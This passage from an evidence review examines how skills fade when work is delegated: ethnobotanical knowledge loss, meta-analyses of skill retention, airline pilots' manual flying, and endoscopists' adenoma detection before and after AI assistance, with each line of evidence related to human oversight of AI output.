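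The database lists events in the order researchers described them. If ethnobotanists share a belief that roads bring schools, which cause knowledge to be lost, their accounts will follow that order and the algorithm will find it. A single case can also contribute up to 22 sequences, so a few communities described in detail may have too much influence on the results. Still, the collection is less one-sided than one made by searching for cases of loss, and it includes the Chácobo survey, which found no general decline.

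### How a change in daily life turns into lost knowledge

*Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush* (2026) notes that researchers usually attribute the loss of knowledge in any one community to several factors at once. Comparisons between people in the same place reveal more about how those factors lead to the loss.

The simplest step in the loss of knowledge is that people have fewer occasions to practise. In *Cultural change and loss of ethnoecological knowledge among the Isthmus Zapotecs*, Saynes-Vásquez, Caballero and colleagues (2013) tested 300 male heads of family in southern Mexico. Half lived mainly by farming, hunting or logging, and half worked in construction, trade, services or the professions. Each man saw pressed specimens and photographs of 30 local plants and answered five questions about each one.

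| Average number of plants, out of 30 | Farmers, hunters and loggers | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the plant | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Knew its form (tree, shrub, vine and so on) | 28.1 | 18.7 |
| Knew the general name | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Knew the specific name | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| Knew its uses | 23.8 | 12.7 |

Men who worked off the land recognised about two-thirds as many plants as the farmers did, but could give the specific name of fewer than half as many. Perhaps familiarity outlasts usable knowledge, but it is also easier to say you recognise a plant than to name it. In the 1950s, 70 to 75 percent of the region's workers were subsistence farmers, and by 2000 no more than 35 percent worked the land, so many families had lost daily contact with the plants. But the men in other jobs also tended to have more schooling and better Spanish, and the test doesn't distinguish between forgetting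 the plants and never having learned them.

A radiologist who no longer reads scans unaided is in a similar position to the shopkeeper. The comparison fits production skill closely but evaluation skill less well, because the radiologist still looks at scans every day, while the shopkeeper may seldom look at wild plants.

Sometimes people stop practising a skill because something else does the job. Until the middle of the twentieth century, farmers around Doñana in south-western Spain chose hardy species and grew a mix of crops to protect against drought. *Reinterpreting change in traditional ecological knowledge* (Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García, 2013) describes how pumped groundwater made this unnecessary from the 1960s, while pesticides and fertilisers replaced older ways of preventing pests and aerating the soil. Knowledge of agricultural practices was about 40 percent lower among the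 young than among the old. Knowledge of livestock farming fell by 16.5 percent between the old and the middle-aged, and by under 6 percent between the middle-aged and the young.

The contrast between crops and livestock makes it more likely that knowledge was really lost. If young people knew less only because they'd had less time to learn, they should have lagged about equally in both.

Doñana is the closest of these cases to delegated AI work. In both, a tool does the task well, so people have no daily use for the skill of managing without it and may not miss that skill until the tool fails. The main difference is that an AI system's error may not be as obvious as a dry well.

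Schooling takes up the years in which children would otherwise have learned traditional knowledge. In the Samburu region of northern Kenya, adolescent boys traditionally herd the family's livestock, sometimes for months at a time, but more and more now go to school. In *A comparison of traditional plant knowledge between students and herders*, Bruyere, Trimarco and Lemungesi (2016) asked 33 schoolboys and 26 young herders to name every plant within a metre of ten points along a 100-metre riverside path. On average, the herders named 38 plants and the students 20. Of 15 plants that elders considered especially important, the herders knew about 13 and the students about nine.

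The students had lost knowledge of some plants more than others. Nearly all of them could name a common acacia, as could the herders, but only 9 percent could name *Cissus quadrangularis*, a climbing plant that 58 percent of the herders knew. How often a boy herded predicted his score better than anything else the researchers recorded, and accounted for 30 percent of the variation in scores.

School may not explain the whole gap. Bruyere and colleagues picked the students at random but recruited willing herders at a livestock market, and herders who knew their plants may have been more likely to volunteer. There are also slight signs in their data that students might catch up after primary school. Evidence from other communities is mixed. Among the Tsimane', whose teachers were Tsimane' and taught in their own language with local examples, more schooling was associated with only slightly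 less plant knowledge. Bruyere and colleagues also cite a study that compared Tzeltal Maya children's plant knowledge 40 years apart and found that it had persisted despite modernisation and more schooling.

Trainees who spend their first working years checking AI drafts also lose time for learning. They are only partly like the schoolboy, though, because they still handle contracts or code, while he is indoors learning something else.

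Contact between generations can break even when people don't move. On the Chinese island of Hainan, gibbons now survive in only one reserve. For *Differential loss of components of traditional ecological knowledge*, Turvey, Bryant and McClune (2018) interviewed 709 people around seven reserves and asked whether they had heard any stories about gibbons or knew any uses for them. Only 99 offered anything relevant. People who lived near the surviving gibbons, or in most places that had lost them recently, told more folktales than people in places where gibbons had been gone for decades.

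The researchers suggest that stories faded faster than practical knowledge because mainly elders kept the stories, while younger people had the practical knowledge too. They did not trace who had taught whom, and only 38 people told a folktale, so this explanation is no more than a reasonable guess. It fits with the Samburu herders' accounts of learning about plants when a father or another herder named them while they were out with the animals.

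A junior who asks an AI system instead of a senior colleague misses the same kind of conversation. The comparison with these communities is fairly close for unwritten knowledge, such as why a team distrusts a certain measurement, but poor for the large part of professional knowledge that is in textbooks.

A community can also lose knowledge when it loses its language. A study in *Nature*, summarised in Chinese by 冯 (2026) in *亚马孙植物减少给区域文化遗产带来威胁*, compiled more than 90,000 reports of Amazonian plant use from 1504 to 2023. Of the reports on native plants, 57 percent came from 156 indigenous languages, more than half of which are threatened. The researchers project that losing the threatened languages could shrink the recorded knowledge of Amazonian plants by 26 percent.

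This is a projection, and anyone making one has to assume that knowledge is lost along with the language people expressed it in. Some of the knowledge may survive in Spanish or Portuguese. Keeping the language doesn't guarantee keeping the knowledge either, as Ullah and colleagues found among the Mòcheno speakers of the Alps. Similarly, more than 70 percent of people in the Zapotec region still spoke the language in 2000, but the men in other occupations did badly on plant names.

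The parallel with AI is weak, because AI systems write in the professions' own terms and overseers still read those terms every day.

Finally, people can lose the basic knowledge that later learning builds on, as Jotï children may if they learn few trees early on. Sun (2026) makes a related argument about professional ecologists in *Thirty years after "The Naturalists Are Dying Off"*. Conservation biology now has global databases, satellite images and AI, but less support for people who can identify species in the field. If fewer people can do this, errors can enter the data everyone else uses. Sun adds that the loss may weaken ecologists' ability to evaluate predictive models, particularly as climate change and invasive species disrupt past ecological relationships.

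This is close to a direct example of oversight, since it involves checking a model's forecast against what lives in a wood. But Sun presents the link to model evaluation only as a possibility. A test would give field naturalists and desk-based modellers the same flawed forecasts and count the errors each group caught.

### Where knowledge lasted

Communities that kept their knowledge had usually kept using it. *Wild food knowledge beyond documentation* (2026), which synthesizes a collection of recent studies, concludes that knowledge is most resilient where gathering remains part of subsistence, work, trade or everyday life. Memory and identity matter too, but they seem to need the support of regular practice. *Searching for a ghost* (2026) describes how foraging knowledge declined along with daily work on the land in Gozo, Kasos and a district of Corsica. No earlier survey exists for Gozo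 or Kasos, so the evidence of decline there comes from old people's life stories and from records of similar places.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who know their plants well have more reason to keep gathering them. The best evidence that practice matters comes from differences between kinds of work. Among the Tsimane', wage labour that took people away from the forest was associated with less plant knowledge, while selling forest goods or farm produce was not. In the Tanga region of Tanzania, a market for medicinal plants helped preserve knowledge of them, according to one of the papers Aswani and colleagues reviewed. People seem to keep their knowledge when the work they earn money from still involves handling the plants.

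Teaching customs are the other common factor. When Aswani and colleagues grouped their papers by shared features, 90 percent of those reporting persistence fell into one cluster of 13. The explanations in that cluster included enduring taboos and beliefs, traditional ways of teaching and flexible farming techniques. New teachers sometimes take over. In one Patagonian community, families began to pass on the plant knowledge that shamans had once taught, and Tyrolean chefs now teach restaurant staff about traditional foods they would once have learned about at home.

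*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026) found that people of different ages in north-eastern Brazil differed little in their knowledge of plants and their sense of how plentiful those plants were, even though the forest had deteriorated. The paper suggests that continued teaching may explain this. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap between young and old.

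Knowledge also lasts by changing. In a valley of the western Alps, people now widely use lemon balm, dandelion and bilberry as remedies, though nobody there gathered them forty years ago. *Renegotiating situativity* suggests that popular herbals may have spread several of these uses. People in the valley now combine what they learn from neighbours, experts, school, books and mass media. A count of remedies would show a gain, but a villager who learned about lemon balm from a paperback depends on its author to be right and has less of the local experience that would expose a mistake.

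### Programmes that pair elders with learners

Many communities have tried to restart the teaching. *Scoping Review of Outdoor and Land-Based Prevention Programs for Indigenous Youth* (Price, Weaselhead-Running Crane and Weybright, 2025) found 153 programmes in the United States and Canada that take young people out on the land. Elders share their knowledge in 63 percent of them, and participants practise subsistence skills in 65 percent. About a fifth are yearly camps of up to a week, and only 35 percent last longer than nine days or run through the year.

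Thirty-three studies measured outcomes of such programmes and found benefits mainly in self-esteem, mental health, cultural pride and ties to the community. None of these results shows whether a participant can now find the right plant. This is partly because Price and colleagues reviewed only programmes with a mental, emotional or behavioural health aim.

There is better evidence that a goose-hunting programme among the Cree of James Bay, in northern Ontario, provided food than that it passed on knowledge. The organisers paid for transport and supplied steel shot, and 62 hunters and 11 elders and helpers took part in 2011 and 2012. *Harvest Programs in First Nations of Subarctic Canada* (Tsuji, Tsuji and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hunters shared 3,684 geese in 2011, and that in one community the birds reached at least 76 percent of homes. Earlier work had found that young people's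 intake of protein and iron went up. The evidence on the passing on of knowledge comes from interviews with participants. Older hunters stressed how important it was for the young to learn on the land, but this is weak evidence of how much the young learned.

The Samburu researchers, Bruyere and colleagues, ran their own pilot. Elders took selected students on a three-day trip into nearby protected areas, and the students then helped them teach plant lessons after school. The elders were satisfied with the chance to teach. The researchers did not measure the effect on the students, though they could have done so by repeating the plant walk they had already used as a test.

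Language programmes offer a more intensive model. In the Master-Apprentice programme, which began in California in the 1990s, a fluent elder and an adult learner spend many hours a week together, speaking only the elder's language while they cook, shop or drive. The learner practises constantly and gets immediate correction, which is much closer than a week at camp to how people once learned about plants. But the programme aims to produce new speakers, and the pair would have to spend some of those hours in the woods for the learner to learn about plants as well.

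The programmes therefore provide much less evidence about knowledge than the everyday work of the people in these studies does. The clearest measured contrast is still between Samburu boys who herd and boys who do not.

### When a loss is an adaptation

Some loss of plant knowledge is harmless. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García argue that researchers have tended to treat traditional knowledge as fixed, and so to see any change as damage. People have always dropped knowledge that no longer helped them and developed more where they needed it. As the Tsimane' settled in one place, they wanted larger and more durable houses, and they seem to have been learning more about plants for building even as they reported fewer wild foods and medicines. On this view, people may know fewer plant remedies simply because they have a clinic that works.

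The argument is reasonable, and it applies to AI too. Few people worry that most programmers can no longer write machine code by hand. If AI systems draft routine contracts reliably, a lawyer who has forgotten the standard clauses may have lost nothing important.

Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García argue that the harm from losing knowledge depends on whether a society can still generate, pass on and apply knowledge. The Tsimane' largely kept this ability because they still lived from the forest and controlled their land. In Doñana, farmers came to rely on outside technology and expertise. The national park, created in 1969, also shut local people out of managing the protected land and banned practices such as the use of fire, so they could no longer experiment there. They lost both particular techniques and the means of working out new ones.

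Aswani and colleagues worry less about mixing old and new knowledge, which in their experience causes no net loss. But even if the total amount of knowledge stays level, people can lose the ability to add to it, as when a village replaces thirty remedies it discovered itself with thirty from a book. To test for this loss, researchers would have to give people a problem that neither their elders nor the book had covered, such as a new crop pest, and see who could work out what to do.

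## Laboratory and simulator studies of skills left unpractised

Unlike most surveys of plant knowledge, a retention study can separate forgetting from never having learned, because the researchers know what each person could do before the break. They train participants on a task until each one reaches a set standard, such as two runs in a row without an error. They then test the participants again after a period without practice, called the retention interval. Skill decay is measured as the drop in score from the end of training to the retest.

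In the first studies of unpractised skills, psychologists experimented on themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, recounts that Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type over five months and tested himself again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. Both men had lost skill but regained it faster than they had first acquired it.

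### How much people lose, and how fast

One study may measure words typed per minute and another the errors a student makes while inserting a breathing tube. To combine them, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) converts each result into an effect size, which here is the drop in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A person who was average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation now scores lower than 84 percent of the group did at the end of training. The same loss takes a person from the 90th percentile to about the 61st.

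The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), drew 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports its figures and repeats the analysis for procedural skills only (learned actions that involve movement), using studies from the same period.

| Time without practice | Loss in Arthur and colleagues, all skills (number of results) | Loss in Tatel's repeat, accuracy of procedural skills (number of results) |
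|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The losses are measured in standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues' figure for the first week leaves out three results from intervals of less than a day, which showed no loss. For intervals over a year, Tatel's text gives Arthur and colleagues' figure as 1.40 instead of 1.27.

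Arthur and colleagues concluded in 1998 that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, but the losses they reported don't rise steadily with time. Time alone can't explain why the loss was greater after two weeks than after two months, so the studies with short intervals must have used tasks that people forget faster. Some of those studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, a task that Tatel's repeat of the analysis leaves out. Half of the 1998 results came from intervals of a week or less, and only three came from intervals of more than a year.

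*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Ackerman, is much larger, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Tatel and Ackerman fit a straight line through the results to estimate how much skill people lose with each extra month without practice. The average gains from training in the table below come from Tatel's earlier dissertation.

| What the test measured | Average gain from training | Further loss per month without practice | Time until half the gain is gone |
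|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | about 6.5 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | about 13 months |
| Both combined | 2.47 | 0.06 | about 11 months |

On the fitted line, accuracy loses half of its average gain in a little over six months. Half the gain is about 0.75, and the line starts 0.25 below the level at the end of training, so accuracy has about 0.5 left to fall, at 0.08 a month. The starting gap suggests that people lose some skill within days and then decline more slowly, which a straight line can't show.

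These are averages over very different tasks. In the dissertation, the length of the break explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy between studies, and 5 percent of the variation in speed. Nearly half of the breaks were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year, so the estimates for long breaks depend on few studies.

### What makes a skill fade faster or slower

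Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis by Wang, also found more decay on tasks with greater mental demands. Tatel's repeat of the 1998 analysis fits this pattern, since the loss in the first week almost disappeared once tasks without movement were excluded.

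Wang also found that people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as taking a rifle apart, faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target. Arthur and colleagues had found the opposite, but most of the continuous tasks in their collection were also mental, which may explain their result. In Tatel's data, the two kinds of task differed clearly only in tests that combined speed and accuracy.

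People retained accuracy better on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and there were signs that they also retained it better on complex tasks than on simple ones. This is mildly encouraging for professional skills, which are real and complex. But the two effects are hard to separate, because laboratory tasks tend to be simple.

Overlearning, or continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, is supposed to make a skill last even when it doesn't raise the score any further. A 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, although 87 percent of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough to tell how far people had overlearned. Tatel suspects that retention depends on whether a skill has become automatic, which rarely happens during training. Most participants in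 these studies had only just learned the task, so a radiologist with twenty years of practice would probably decline more slowly than the study averages, though a trainee who moved to checking AI output after a year might not.

Even occasional practice seems to help a lot. In studies where participants had some chance to perform the task during the interval, they lost about 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss. The comparison uses only a tenth of the accuracy results, and speed showed no clear benefit, but it suggests that an overseer who still does a few cases unaided keeps much more accuracy than one who does none.

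How people are tested also affects how large the loss appears. Suppose a golfer returns after a year, misses the first putt by two feet and lands the next nine close to the hole. The average of the ten putts understates the loss, because the golfer was relearning during the test. This may help explain why 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation showed people doing better after the break than before it. Most of those came from breaks of a week or less, but 122 came from longer ones.

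People can also trade accuracy for speed. In studies that reported both, losses in speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.16). A hospital that tracked only how quickly its doctors cleared AI-marked scans could therefore fail to notice that they were becoming less accurate.

### Relearning a lost skill

Psychologists call the time a person saves when relearning a skill "savings". If someone needed 50 days to reach a standard and needs 10 to reach it again, the savings are 80 percent. A person can do badly on the first retest and still have large savings, so a low score on it doesn't mean the training was wasted.

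Skill decay is therefore less alarming in some situations than in others for a company or hospital that has delegated work to AI. If a hospital loses its scan-reading tool for three months, its experienced radiologists may be slow and unreliable at first and then recover. The hospital can plan for this by, for example, having two people read each scan in the first weeks. But being able to relearn quickly doesn't help a doctor who has to catch the tool's mistake during routine work after a year without reading a scan unaided. Tatel makes the same point about resuscitation. Wobbling at first does little harm to an adult getting back on a bicycle, but a patient's survival may depend on the first chest compressions.

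People who once had the skill can relearn it faster than newcomers can learn it, and by the time an organisation needs to train newcomers, it might have nobody left to teach them.

There is little evidence on how quickly professionals recover lost skills. Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, a report on a workshop for airline training managers, states that a very experienced pilot with good handling skills can make up for weeks or even months away in less than one simulator session. This is the opinion of people who retrain pilots, and it concerns aircraft handling. Tatel, however, cites a study of tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the skill.

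### Airline pilots without their automation

A pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on resembles an AI overseer more closely than someone who has stopped working does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average, including more than 600 in the past year. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the latter displays which control movements to make). None still practised navigating by radio beacons, the method the flight computer had replaced.

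The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much of the automation was on and counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments on autopilot and 7 of 48 when flying by hand on basic instruments, a difference that chance could explain. They did worst during the missed approach when they used partial automation, steering by hand but following the flight director. They strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 on basic instruments alone.

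Without the flight computer, the pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged where to break off the approach, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot got through all three phases without a navigation error.

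The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them.

| Fault | Pilots (of 16) who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
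| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly everyone noticed each problem, but many didn't work out what it was or act in time. In the airspeed case, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

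About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the flight computer on and 5 percent with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, attentive checking would also give overseers practice. But the correlation is based on 16 people, and losing track of navigation may make it harder for a pilot to follow the automation.

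The study also has no earlier scores for the same pilots. They were worse at navigating than at steering, and lack of practice is a likely reason, but some of them may never have been much better at navigating.

Other studies suggest that hand control holds up less well without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, so a long career didn't protect the skill. This study measured how far pilots strayed, while Casner and colleagues counted only the larger errors. The two studies could both be right if pilots become less precise well before they become unsafe.

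*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) is harder to reconcile with the 747 results. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. They still believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

### Pilots who stopped flying

Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, repeatedly gave newly qualified private pilots the same flight test. Of the 42 who began, 21 were available for the last test. By then they had become significantly worse at every task except one that involved using a checklist. Among those who had no further training, nearly all of the decline happened in the first eight months. Further training delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

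Mental and procedural errors were common. At the last check, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70 percent began at least one stall exercise incorrectly.

The pilots could judge their overall skill moderately well but had almost no idea which tasks they could no longer do well. Their scores on a written test also fell over the first eight months, but those scores were unrelated to their errors in flight. If the same is true of AI overseers, an employer could not rely on a written exam or the overseers' own confidence to judge whether they can still catch a mistake.

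*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator, focused on mental skills. In it, 24 airline pilots flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator. Eight were current, eight had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Eleven of those who had been away returned five months later for a second test.

Pilots who had been away still understood how an aircraft flies and knew the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble remembering how the flight computer and the autopilot's modes interact. They often knew what information they wanted but not which page it was on. They also seemed slightly slower to gather information, combine it and make estimates. At the second test, some declined a request from air traffic control that they had accepted five months earlier, because they didn't want to do the arithmetic.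 Of the five who accepted, three got the required rate of climb wrong.

All 24 pilots still made a stable approach in the first test, as did 10 of the 11 in the second, and the other pilot broke off the landing. The differences between groups are suggestive at best, because each group had only eight people and researchers judged mental skills largely from what pilots said and did. Half of the pilots entered a holding pattern (a loop flown while waiting for clearance) incorrectly, and those who were current did no better, so time away can't explain the errors. Even working pilots may seldom practise this task, though the study didn't test this.

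### From flying an aircraft to checking AI output

If the best available estimate, a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month, also applied to AI oversight, skill would fall by about one standard deviation a year. For radiologists whose detection rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, that would be a loss of four points a year, the same as in the imaginary Department A, where readers lost practice. The loss would be ten points a year if the standard deviation were ten points.

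But the estimate comes from studies of movement. Tatel excluded tasks that require no physical action, such as visual search and multiple-choice tests. Finding a small bleed on a scan is largely visual search, and finding a missing clause in a contract involves almost no movement. The older results suggest that mental skills fade faster, but they come partly from people memorising nonsense syllables. A lawyer's knowledge of contracts is connected by meaning, unlike a list of syllables, so it may last longer.

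Participants in a typical retention study also stop practising completely, while overseers still see the material they check. Seeing the material should slow the loss of the skills used in checking, but it would do less to preserve the skills that the tool has taken over, such as searching an unmarked scan from top to bottom.

The instrument faults in the 747 study come closest, among these experiments, to testing evaluation skill. It is reassuring that the pilots usually noticed them, but two of the three faults affected only one instrument while a correct one was in view elsewhere in the cockpit. When an AI tool misses a bleed, the doctor usually has no second reading to compare it with.

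## Records of professionals and entry-level jobs since AI arrived

Some professionals have worked with AI long enough for researchers to compare their performance before and after it arrived. The best-known comparison comes from colonoscopy, because clinics already record how often each doctor finds something abnormal. In most other professions, the records cover how much work people did, who reviewed it and who got hired, so researchers have to infer any change in skill.

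### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctor missed, but higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected polyps on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the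 three months or so before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

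The centres introduced the AI tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and the data end on 9 March 2022, so no doctor had used it there for more than 15 weeks. The data include 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop came after "long-term AI use", but the dates in their paper don't support that description.

The doctors also kept doing examinations unassisted, averaging 34 each in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. In Tatel and Ackerman's retention studies, even beginners who stopped practising altogether mostly lost accuracy slowly.

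More plausibly, the doctors changed how they worked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a tool become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when they had AI assistance. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause is a lazy habit or a lost skill, but the habit should be easier to correct.

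The fall also varied a lot between centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after, without AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates fell most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the unassisted examinations in the second period but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Most of the 19 doctors did worse and only four improved, so the fall was widespread, but its size depends heavily on a few doctors.

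The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, but there were only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

### Other explanations for the fall

Who got AI in the second period depended on the date, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and much changed between them. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with a heavier workload may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months.

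Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work may have affected the results. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which they could have used to test this.

The patients also differed between the two periods. In the second, more were men and more were sedated. Both differences would normally raise the detection rate, so the researchers consider the fall more notable. But the patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The researchers didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination.

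Detection rates could also drift over time for unrelated reasons. The researchers reply that they kept the periods short and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much within a few months. This is reasonable, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors lost skill.

The results on AI days are the most puzzling part of the study. In randomised trials, tools of this kind raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. In the second period, the Polish doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI. This was better than on their days without it but below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the unassisted doctors used for comparison have got worse through exposure to it. A simpler possibility is that something such as healthier patients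 or hurried doctors lowered detection throughout the second period, and the tool made up for part of the drop. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could also be due to chance.

Doctors who wrote to the journal mostly accepted the finding and argued about what it meant. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have shifted their attention from searching each frame to other tasks, such as making sure they had seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

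### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

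| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing access to it. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three improved. Given the margin of error, the study can't rule out a moderate decline of about five percentage points in the experienced group.

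The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. They were still learning, and their examinations after the AI was removed came, on average, about 17 months after their first ones without it. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Two of those three had started with the lowest rates in the group, so their near absence raised the group's average. The apparent rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and patients.

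Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. If so, it is closer to reliance than to skill decay. But nobody measured the Norwegians' unassisted work while they were using AI, so there is no evidence that their performance dipped and then recovered.

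A Japanese study with an arrangement closer to the Polish one found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

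This weakens the explanation that unassisted performance suffers whenever AI is available on other days. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Okumura's group also urges caution in *Reply to Henry and East* because deskilling studies differ so much in length and method.

Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. With only six people, one talented trainee could account for the difference.

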